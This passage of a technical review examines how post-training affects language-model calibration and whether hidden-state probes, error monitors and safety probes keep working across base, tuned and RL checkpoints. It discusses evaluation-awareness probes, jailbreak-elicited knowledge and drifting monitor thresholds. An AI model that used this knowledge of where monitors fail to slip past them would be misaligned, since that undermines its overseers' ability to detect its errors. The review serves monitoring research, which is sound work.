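| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 58% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU-Pro | 30% | 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 74% | 0.25 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.48 | 96% |

These models assign probabilities close to 1 to their answers regardless of the benchmark, so their ECE roughly equals their error rate. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will indicate its accuracy on hard questions.

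Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe calculating ECE over all four options of every MMLU question, but their numbers fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone. A model that is certain of one option and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its chosen answers, and the published figure for Gemma 3 4B is 0.42.

Released instruct models have gone through several kinds of training, so it is hard to tell which one made their calibration worse. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied only supervised tuning to base models, using public instruction datasets. Llama 3 8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tulu 3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes. Gemma 2 2B ended at about 0.35 with all three. The choice of data clearly affects calibration for some models, and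 supervised tuning can produce severe overconfidence without any preference training.

The effect also appears on questions far from the training data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on two of these datasets and tested them in dozens of languages. On GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, ECE rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, from 0.051 to 0.317 in the worst case. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. An operator who monitors answers in one language can't assume that tuning on data in another won't affect the monitor.

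In the same experiments, however, tuning lowered Mistral 7B's ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13 on MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual test.

Tuning on OpenHermes also lowered the models' average entropy over the answer options. On GlobalMMLU, where the maximum is two bits, it fell from 1.79 to 0.95 bits for Gemma 2 2B and from 1.59 to 1.35 bits for Llama 3.1 8B. A monitor that flagged answers above 1.5 bits would flag far fewer after either update.

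### P(True) and the ownership of an answer

P(True), the model's own estimate that a proposed answer is correct, also becomes less calibrated after post-training. Averaged over the six pairs of base and instruct models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 for base models, 0.27 for instruct models with the plain prompt and 0.29 with the chat template. The template's effect was inconsistent, lowering ECE in three of the six instruct models.

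Whether the answer appears in the model's turn or the user's matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether an answer was correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, P(True) averaged 0.158 higher and ECE 0.098 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. They call this ownership bias. ECE was also higher on average for school mathematics, questions built around common misconceptions, and a version of MMLU without listed options. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, both confidence and ECE were about 0.08 higher.

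An operator can use this without retraining the model, by placing the answer in the user's message before asking for P(True). The gain varies by model. ECE fell by 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B but by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B, although Qwen3 4B's confidence fell by 0.16. Changing the framing also changes every score, so the operator has to set a new threshold.

### Entropy over longer text

Measurements on free-running text seem to contradict all this. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two quantities:

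H = E[−log p(ŷ)], for text ŷ that the model writes

L = E[−log p(y)], for text y that people wrote

A model is called entropy calibrated if its uncertainty about its own text (H) equals its loss on human text (L). In the experiments, models received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind.

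Base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text went on, because an unusual token early in a passage makes the next one harder to predict and the errors accumulate. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, so it often brought H closer to L and improved calibration by this measure. The largest tuned models ended with too little entropy. Tuning increased the calibration error in the Llama 3 family, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration, so that result deserves little weight.

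The conflict with the multiple-choice results arises mostly because the two kinds of study define calibration differently. Entropy calibration doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A base model can be well calibrated over four answer letters and still write rambling articles, so a training step that lowers entropy in both settings will worsen its calibration on the letters while improving the articles. Tuning also raised L, which means the tuned models gave human text a lower probability. Lowering the sampling temperature likewise reduced entropy and raised L.

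A monitor that averages entropy over a long answer needs a threshold that depends on the answer's length as well as on the model. A base model's average rises as answers get longer, so the threshold should be calibrated on answers of the length that users receive.

### How a reward turns into confidence

If RLHF reached the exact optimum of its objective, the new probability of an answer y would be

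π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. With two possible answers, a and b, this becomes a simple shift in log-odds:

new log-odds of a = old log-odds of a + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.70 to answer a and 0.30 to answer b, and answers it gives a probability of 0.70 are correct 70% of the time. The reward model scores a higher than b by 1, and β is 0.5. Training then adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the log-odds of a, raising them from ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 to 2.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.945. Greedy decoding still gives answer a, which still has a 70% chance of being correct, so the model's probability is now about 25 percentage points too high.

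Rewarding correctness directly has a similar effect. Let c be the chance that a is correct, and let training pay 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers a with probability π earns

cπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

on average. This is a straight line in π, so for any c above 0.5 the best policy is to answer a every time. Pretraining is different because its loss, −c ln π − (1 − c) ln(1 − π), is lowest at π = c, which rewards honest probabilities. With a KL penalty the drift under a correctness reward is partial. For c = 0.70 the expected reward gap is 0.4, which takes confidence from 0.70 to 0.84 at β = 0.5 and to 0.99 at β = 0.1.

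Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense relate this to an argument by Kalai and colleagues about benchmarks. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of success has a higher expected score than abstaining. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would make that guess worth −0.8 points on average. This explains well why models answer when they should abstain. Unless training rewards are assigned the same way as benchmark scores, it explains overconfidence on MMLU less directly, because abstaining isn't among the options there.

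Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two findings as evidence that rewards contribute to overconfidence. Reward models tend to prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, and preference optimization can concentrate probability on one answer while neglecting other acceptable ones. Either would produce a reward gap unrelated to correctness. But the experiments with supervised tuning alone produced overconfidence without any reward, so rewards can be only part of the cause.

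Preference training doesn't always make a model more confident. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of ordinary RLHF on two already post-trained models, using two sets of arithmetic problems. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all four comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B, most of the rise came from lost accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 54% to 47%, while the implied mean confidence rose only from 97% to 98%. For Gemma 2 2B on the easier set, MultiArith, ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.127 at an accuracy of 98%. When only 2% of answers are wrong, overconfidence can account for no more than about 0.02 of the ECE, so the model must have become less sure of its correct answers. An operator should therefore check which way confidence moved before correcting it.

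### Why one temperature doesn't undo the shift

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. The operator picks the temperature T that minimises the log loss on a set of labelled answers. In the example with a reward gap of 1, the T that brings 0.945 back to 0.70 is 2.85/0.85 = 3.36. The same reward gap on other questions gives:

| Confidence before training | After training | After dividing by T = 3.36 |
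| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.78 |

Temperature scaling corrects only the middle row. It leaves the doubtful answer's probability too high and makes the reliable answer look doubtful, because training added a constant to the log-odds and temperature can only rescale them. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would restore all three rows. In practice, reward gaps differ from question to question, so subtracting a single constant would not be exact either.

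Hu and colleagues also note that temperature scaling needs labelled answers for each task and can't change accuracy, because it doesn't change which option the model ranks first.

Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when they have more than two options. For example, a model might give two options probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on one question, and on another give one option 0.64 and nine others 0.04 each. The top option's probability is higher on the second question. At T = 2, it falls to 0.55 on the first question and 0.31 on the second, because the higher temperature raises the probabilities of all nine alternatives. A monitor's AUROC can therefore rise or fall after temperature scaling, so operators should measure it again.

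### Two explanations that look inside the model

In their label-smoothing paper, Huang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning harms calibration by making the model's features less diverse. They treat the tuning data as one distribution and the test questions as another, and apply a bound from earlier work by Oh and colleagues. Leaving out smaller terms, it reads

error on new data ≤ error on tuning data + d/σ_min

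Here d is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, after rescaling each feature to unit variance. When features become more alike, σ_min shrinks and the bound loosens. With two features, raising their correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers σ_min from 0.5 to 0.1 and increases the extra term from 4 to 20.

This is weak support, because a looser upper bound on the error doesn't mean that the error grew. The bound is also far too high to be informative. For features of unit variance, σ_min can't exceed 1, so the extra term is at least d, which is in the thousands for a language model's hidden state. The squared error between two probability distributions is never above 2, so the bound allows any amount of miscalibration both before and after tuning. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that fine-tuning reduces diversity. The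 idea may still be right, but testing it would require measuring diversity and calibration at successive points in the same training run.

Du and colleagues tested a more specific mechanism. Some neurons in a model's last layer, called entropy neurons, act rather like a built-in temperature. They write to the hidden state in a direction that the output matrix W maps to almost zero, so they don't directly favour any token. But they make the hidden state longer, so the normalisation step that follows shrinks its components in other directions, which pulls the logits together. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.87. Halving the logits lowers that to 0.67.

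If training had altered these neurons, that could explain the change in confidence. To find them, Du and colleagues took each neuron's output weights w and computed

LogitVar(w) = Var( Ww / (‖W‖ · ‖w‖) )

where ‖W‖ stands for the length of each row of W, taken row by row. A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit has a variance of zero and leaves the softmax unchanged. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, Du and colleagues kept the ten with the lowest variance. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar weight statistics, so Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

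The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares the neurons' weights but not how strongly they fire. Post-training changes the hidden states that reach the last layer, so a neuron with the same output weights could become less active and stop damping the logits. Recording the neurons' activations on the same questions in both models would show whether this happens.

### Whether confidence still ranks errors

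If training shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question, as in the table above, AUROC doesn't change. If the shift varies, the ranking of answers by confidence can change. For example, with β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1.5 raises a confidence of 0.60 to 0.97, while a gap of 0.25 raises 0.90 only to 0.94, so the answer that had lower confidence before training now ranks higher.

In the earlier worked example with normally distributed scores, adding random noise to every score would lower the monitor's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.84 if the noise were unrelated to correctness and had the same standard deviation as the scores.

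The calibration studies report ECE and sometimes the Brier score, but no AUROC before and after tuning, so the evidence on real models is indirect. The Brier scores from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues help a little, if they also describe the chosen answers. A monitor that gave every answer a confidence equal to the accuracy A would have a Brier score of A(1 − A), which is 0.213 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its template. The model's actual score was 0.201, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Its confidence must therefore still separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, despite being far too high overall.

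Gemma 3 4B's Brier score was 0.416, only slightly better than the 0.419 that a model certain of every answer would score. Useful differences may remain between probabilities such as 0.999 and 0.9999, but neither ECE nor the Brier score can detect them. A monitor that stores probabilities in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can't detect them either, because both numbers round to 1. Computing the softmax in 32 bits and saving log-odds preserves any remaining ranking.

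P(True) and the confidence that a model states in words seem to be worse signals of correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted these scores for correct and incorrect answers and generally saw no clear separation.

### Label smoothing

Developers who do their own supervised tuning can limit the damage to output probabilities during training. The usual loss sets a target probability of 1 for each token of the target response, which the model can approach only by pushing the logits ever further apart. Label smoothing lowers this target by taking a small share ε of the probability from the correct token and spreading it evenly over the whole vocabulary. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss is lowest when the correct token's logit is about 14 above the others, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

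Huang and colleagues compared training without label smoothing (ε = 0) and with it (ε = 0.1) for three models, three instruction datasets and three benchmarks. Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 cases. On MMLU, it lowered Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.341 to 0.020 after Tulu 3 training, and Llama 3 8B's from 0.050 to 0.012. MMLU accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. In their multilingual experiments, smoothing also lowered average ECE for every model and dataset, and it raised Gemma 2 2B's entropy on GlobalMMLU from 0.95 to 1.67 bits, close to the base model's 1.79.

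Smoothing helped the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less. According to the label-smoothing paper, this is because the size of the logits depends on the width of the hidden state, so a narrow model with a large vocabulary cannot easily concentrate its probability on one token and has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma 2 2B is also narrow and has an even larger vocabulary, yet it became very overconfident. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits, which is puzzling, since a cap ought to restrain confidence. Width and vocabulary size are therefore not enough to predict whether smoothing will help.

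All these experiments stop after supervised tuning. A later round of preference training could raise confidence again, since its objective has no smoothing term.

### Self-feedback rewards

van Niekerk and colleagues use the model's own confidence as the reward. For each prompt they take the ten most probable first tokens and extend each one greedily into a full reasoning trace. They score a trace by the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the final answer, so probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a score of 0.85. Traces with higher scores count as preferred, and the model trains on these preferences without any human labels. One version fits a reward model and uses PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the other uses DPO.

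The formula for the KL-regularised optimum suggests that this should make overconfidence worse. If the reward were simply the log-probability of the answer, the optimum would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the original distribution at a lower temperature. (Cao and colleagues derive a related rule for whole texts.) At β = 0.5 a confidence of 0.70 would become 0.93.

Even so, the PPO version lowered ECE in four of six comparisons and left it about the same in the other two. Higher accuracy helps explain the reductions. On a commonsense quiz, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, went from 54% to 61% correct while its ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.196. Its implied mean confidence hardly changed, so ECE fell because more of its answers were correct.

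On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B was right 97% of the time with an ECE of 0.161, so it was initially underconfident. Training it to be more confident reduced ECE to 0.051. The DPO version did worse, raising ECE in five of the six comparisons. Self-feedback can improve accuracy and can help an underconfident model, but these results don't show that it corrects overconfidence.

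### Merging with the base model

Hu and colleagues blend the weights of the instruct model with those of its base model. In the simplest form,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_instruct

so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 the instruct model. Their main results use a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. It requires no training and can run without a GPU. For Gemma 3 12B they report:

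| λ | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU-Pro | Instruction following, IFEval | Safety score, ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 48% | 43 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55% | 55 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76% | 58 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77% | 86 |

Every blend shown is more accurate and better calibrated than the instruct model on this benchmark, but the last two columns show losses in instruction following and safety. At λ = 0.5, the model has lost much of its ability to follow instructions. At λ = 0.9, it keeps nearly all of that ability, but ECE is only a fifth lower and the safety score has dropped from 86 to 58. Qwen2.5 7B loses about as much safety at the same setting. The calibration gain at λ = 0.9 can be larger elsewhere. For Llama 3.1 8B on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss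 of accuracy.

Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model is no less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. That comparison doesn't reassure an operator whose users currently get the instruct model. Hu and colleagues also call for thorough safety testing before anyone deploys a merge. Merging requires both sets of weights, and it changes nearly every weight in the model, so any monitor already in place needs to be tested again after the merge.

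## Hidden-state probes across the stages of post-training

A probe trained on a base model usually still ranks examples well on the instruction-tuned version, but its scores shift, and it does much worse if it reads the token where the model forms its answer. In studies that compare the stages one by one, most of the change happens during supervised tuning. Nearly all this evidence comes from probes that detect something other than the model's own errors, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. Error probes also have a weakness that these other probes don't.

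### Truthfulness probes from base to instruct

Du and colleagues tested how well their truthfulness direction transfers from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 to the instruct versions. They fitted the direction on five sets of short statements, such as "The otter is a mammal", and tested it on a sixth set about another topic. The table gives the accuracy of a refit probe and of a frozen probe from the base model, both on the instruct models' hidden states.

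| Statements about | Llama, refit | Llama, frozen | Mistral, refit | Mistral, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

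On average, the frozen probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the refit probe for Llama and 1.9 points more accurate for Mistral. On a version of Llama with supervised tuning only, the frozen probe was ahead by 0.7 points. Du and colleagues dropped the corresponding version of Mistral because it did no better than guessing on these statements. But the refit probe is a plain difference of averages, and a probe trained to minimise its errors might have been more accurate than either.

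Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's hidden states also still pushes its answers from "TRUE" towards "FALSE" or back. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

A small shift in a probe's scores can have little effect on accuracy but double the false-alarm rate at a strict threshold. In the earlier example, the two classes are equally common, their scores follow N(0,1) and N(2,1), and a cut-off halfway between them gives 84% accuracy. If an update raises every score by 0.3, accuracy falls by about one point, which is less than most of the differences in the table. But a threshold set for 1% false alarms now gives 2.1%. Du and colleagues' results are good evidence that the direction still works after post-training, but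 they can't show whether a strict threshold keeps its false-alarm rate.

Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the base and post-trained models while the models judged statements. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to add new representations of facts while leaving the old ones usable. A frozen probe can still read the old representations but may miss information in the new ones.

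Some directions found in a base model don't work in its post-trained version. Du and colleagues also looked for a refusal direction, which makes a model decline a request when added to its hidden states. Adding Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests in a sample. The direction from the supervised-only version made it refuse 98% of them, and the base model's direction only 8%. The harm probes that Shire and Kim tested, by contrast, still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones after updates from base to instruct. Harmfulness depends on the request, while refusal is a behavior that post-training teaches the model. An error probe falls somewhere between the two, because whether an answer is wrong depends on both the question and how the model handles it.

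Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes for other properties transferred less consistently from base to instruct models. They trained probes on three base models to predict the numbers those models give for attributes such as a country's average IQ. They then used the probes to predict how the instruct versions, which normally refuse such questions, would answer when given a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). Many of the probes for countries and occupations did about as well as probes trained on the instruct model. Transfer was often worse for political figures and invented names, although in many of those cases a probe trained on the instruct model also did poorly.

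### Most of the change comes with supervised tuning

The OLMo models are useful here because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops them, releases a checkpoint after each stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows OLMo 2 7B through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each prompt lists several names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. The probe reads the hidden state at the question's last token and predicts which task belongs to that name.

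The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised tuning, then stayed flat. The model's own failures in 400 trials fell from 194 to 58 after supervised tuning, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning therefore made the right pairing easier to read from the hidden state and made the model more likely to give it. Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the same procedure at every checkpoint, so these figures show what a probe can read at each stage, not how a probe left unchanged since the base model would perform.

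*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares the directions of probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test or like ordinary use. For each checkpoint of OLMo 3, the direction is the average difference between hidden states across 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The directions from the supervised, DPO and final Think checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The probe's AUROC also rose at supervised tuning and then levelled off.

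A simple model gives a sense of what such a cosine could cost. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in all directions, and the two classes differ only along the new model's direction. A frozen probe whose direction has cosine c with the new one then sees the gap between the classes shrink by the factor c. If the refit probe has a gap of 2 standard deviations, as in the worked example,

AUROC of the frozen probe = Φ(2c/√2)

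| Cosine with the new direction | AUROC of the frozen probe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (refit probe) | 0.921 |
| 0.998 | 0.921 |
| 0.83 | 0.880 |
| 0.72 | 0.846 |

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true loss can be far larger or smaller. Shire and Kim cite a study of base-model probes by Tsatsos (2026), which found that the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicts whether a probe still works. A cosine also does not account for the probe's bias or the average hidden state, so even at a cosine of 0.998, the scores may have moved past an old threshold.

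The later stages of a standard pipeline seem to disturb probes little, but reinforcement learning can still harm them. Ravulapalli and Chadha also studied a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code, with no supervised tuning in between. During training, the accuracy of a frozen probe for the name–task pairs fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refit at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so retraining the probe would have recovered about half of the loss. The other half is less certain, because another of their tests on the same model found no clear trend in the refit probe. The contrast with OLMo 2 suggests that the effect depends on how much training a stage involves and the checkpoint it starts from, as well as on the algorithm.

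### The judged text and the answer position

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. The main experiments used German texts, some written by people and some by AI, and six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. Each prompt gives a text, asks whether a human or an AI wrote it, and ends with the word "Answer:". Hidden states can't depend on later tokens, so the question doesn't affect the hidden states of the text before it. The model produces its answer from the hidden state at the last token, which must combine information from the text and the question.

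Laubrock trained probes in two places, on the hidden states averaged over the text and on the hidden state of the last token of the prompt. To measure transfer, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model and tested it on the final model, then did the reverse, and compared both with probes trained and tested on the same model. The measure is d′, which for normal scores with equal spread is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. It converts to AUROC as

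AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

so the worked example, with an AUROC of 0.92, has a d′ of 2.

At the text positions, moving a probe between models lowered d′ by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged over the models. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the layers. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.96, a d′ loss of 0.15 would reduce the AUROC to 0.95, while a loss of 0.7 to 1.9 would reduce it to between 0.90 and 0.66.

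Many of the text probes scored so high that the test could hardly detect a loss. On summaries of textbook chapters, 89% of the d′ values were at the maximum that the number of texts allows. Short chat messages, truncated to 25 words, were harder to tell apart and so provide a fairer test. The largest loss for any model on these messages was 0.16.

The transfer test was also easier than real use because Laubrock rescaled each model's hidden states with that model's own means and standard deviations before applying a probe. A frozen monitor would keep using those of the model it was trained on. Rescaling removes any shift common to all texts, so the results show whether the probe's direction transfers between models, but not whether its threshold does.

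Retraining the probes didn't always restore the signal at the last token. In four of the six model families, probes trained and tested on the final model did worse there than the base model's own probes on at least one set of texts. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.52 on newspaper articles and by 0.90 on textbook summaries. An operator whose retrained probe does badly at the last token should try another position before concluding that the model no longer contains the information.

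The probes that transferred so well may have relied on little more than word choice. On the chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes on hidden states at the last token. A probe on the average input embedding (the vector for each token before the first layer) reached 1.48. Post-training doesn't change the words in a prompt, so a probe that relies on them can easily keep working afterward. A useful check for an uncertainty monitor is to train a word-frequency classifier to predict errors from the question and the answer. If it does as well as the probe, good transfer across an update is weak evidence that the probe detects anything about the model's knowledge.

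The models' own judgments of authorship were a much worse signal than the probes, and post-training made them worse. The d′ of the answers, computed from the log-odds of "AI" against "human", fell by 0.34 on average. Some post-trained models gave higher log-odds of "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. The answers also became more extreme. The standard deviation of the log-odds among texts of the same class was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the final ones. P(True) is also a one-word judgment that the model makes at the end of a prompt, so post-training may change it in a similar way.

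### Swapping layers and hidden states

To locate the change, Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. This technique, known as model stitching, is possible because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights. If post-training altered only the final step from representation to answer, the upper layers would decide how well a hybrid judges the texts. The results on textbook summaries, converted to AUROC, show that they don't:

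| | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Base layers below, tuned layers above | 0.66 (first 8 from base) | 0.50 (first 16 from base) |
| Tuned layers below, base layers above | 0.36 (first 8 tuned) | 0.37 (first 6 tuned) |

Both models have 32 layers, and replacing a fairly small number of early ones was enough to cause or undo the decline. Some hybrids did better or worse than both of their source models, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the pattern. On the chat messages, putting base layers at the bottom of the tuned model removed much of the effect of tuning, but putting the first 8 tuned layers into the base model did not reproduce it.

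Stitching replaces the computation for every token, so it can't show where in the prompt the change takes effect. To find out, Laubrock used activation patching, which replaces one model's hidden states at chosen tokens in one layer with another model's. At layer 16, giving the Apertus base model the tuned model's states for the text left its AUROC at 0.62, while giving it the tuned model's states for the question lowered its AUROC to 0.38. Giving the tuned model the base model's question states raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.61.

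OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at that layer, and replacing its text states had no effect at any of the 12 layers tested. In Apertus, however, the text states carried part of the difference up to layer 12. In both models, the difference lay in the states after the text from layer 14 onward.

So the weights that matter are in the early layers, but by the middle of the network their effect shows up in the tokens that follow the text. Tuning changes how those tokens gather information from the text. A probe on the text can therefore keep working while the model's answer changes, so its success is weak evidence that signals read from the answer still work.

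The timing in these two models matches the other OLMo results. On the textbook summaries, the answers changed at supervised tuning and then changed little in the later stages. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as the Instruct version of OLMo 3, where the decline on chat messages came with DPO.

Laubrock also tested how little training it takes to change a model's answers. One set of OLMo 2 base models trained on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts with correct authorship labels, and another set trained on the same material with random labels. On new news texts, the AUROC of the answers was almost 1 with correct labels and 0.54 with random ones. Training with correct labels made the answers on chat messages worse than chance, at 0.34, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chats in the same way. The probes on the text changed little. An update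 that includes a few thousand examples of a model judging answers could similarly change P(True) while barely affecting a text probe. It might improve P(True) on some kinds of question and worsen it on others.

### A truth probe that misses the word "not"

Authorship might be an unusual case, so Laubrock repeated the tests on the truth of statements, using public data. On this task, supervised tuning improved the model's answers. The table compares the model's answers on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," with the outputs of two probes at the last token of the prompt. One probe was trained on negated statements and the other on plain ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India."

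| AUROC on negated statements | Base | After supervised tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B, probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B, probe trained on plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 7B, model's answers | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, probe trained on plain statements | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, model's answers | 0.27 | 1.00 |

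An AUROC of 0.18 means that the probe ranks about 82% of pairs of true and false statements in the wrong order. In the base models, the probe trained on plain statements seems to have learned whether a city and a country match and ignored the "not". After supervised tuning, a probe trained on the same data handled negation at least partly.

Each of these probes was trained on the model it reads, so the change did not come from using a frozen probe. The same training recipe can produce a probe that generalises differently after the model is updated. Du and colleagues' transfer tests don't cover this because they used only affirmative statements. Operators of an uncertainty monitor should test its probe on kinds of questions that were missing from the probe's training data, and repeat the test after refitting the probe.

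Post-training can also change how a model represents the text being judged, as it does with negated statements. Laubrock gave the OLMo 2 base model the tuned model's layer-12 hidden states for the statement only, which produced 82% of the improvement in d′. The effect was the same size or slightly smaller when the question came after the statement, so the tuned model must represent a negated statement differently even before it reads the question. In Apertus and two Gemma 3 models, the statement's states produced at most 19% to 45% of the improvement. Text positions are still safer to probe than the answer position, but post-training can change how some properties are represented there.

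### Probes that predict errors

An error probe can fail even if an update leaves every hidden state unchanged, because the update can change which answers are wrong. Suppose a monitor covers equal numbers of arithmetic and history questions, and the old model gets 60% of the arithmetic and 20% of the history wrong. A probe that has learned only to give arithmetic questions a higher alarm score has an AUROC of 0.71. If an update cuts the arithmetic error rate to 10%, the same probe's AUROC falls to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Authorship and truth probes don't have this problem, since their labels don't depend on the model.

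The closest evidence on whether this happens in practice is *Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2027 conference. It concerns probes that predict the errors of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. According to Shire and Kim, who describe its findings but not the measurements behind them, post-training mostly adds a constant to the probe's scores, so the probe still ranks wrong answers above right ones, but its probabilities become miscalibrated. This is encouraging for ranking, because post-training also changes the errors that these probes have to predict. However, vision-language models may differ from text-only ones, and because the result holds only for most updates, an update could still fix exactly the errors that a probe has learned to expect.

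Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous submissions on safety probes, again with few figures:

- *The base case* (2026) trained probes on the base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, then applied each one unchanged to the other checkpoints. Rankings survived, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms drifted. It drifted less when the starting point was already a post-trained model.
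- *Fighting the drift* (2026) followed frozen probes through supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. It found a gap between frozen and refit probes, most of which appeared after the supervised stage.

The two papers seem to disagree about how well frozen probes hold up, possibly because they use different measures. *Fighting the drift* reports the detection rate at 1% false alarms as well as AUROC, and the detection rate is much more sensitive. In the worked example, reducing the distance between the classes from 2 to 1.7 standard deviations lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89, but detection drops from 37% to 27% when the threshold is reset to give 1% false alarms. AUROC alone could therefore suggest that the ranking had survived, even though the monitor had lost more than a quarter of its detections.

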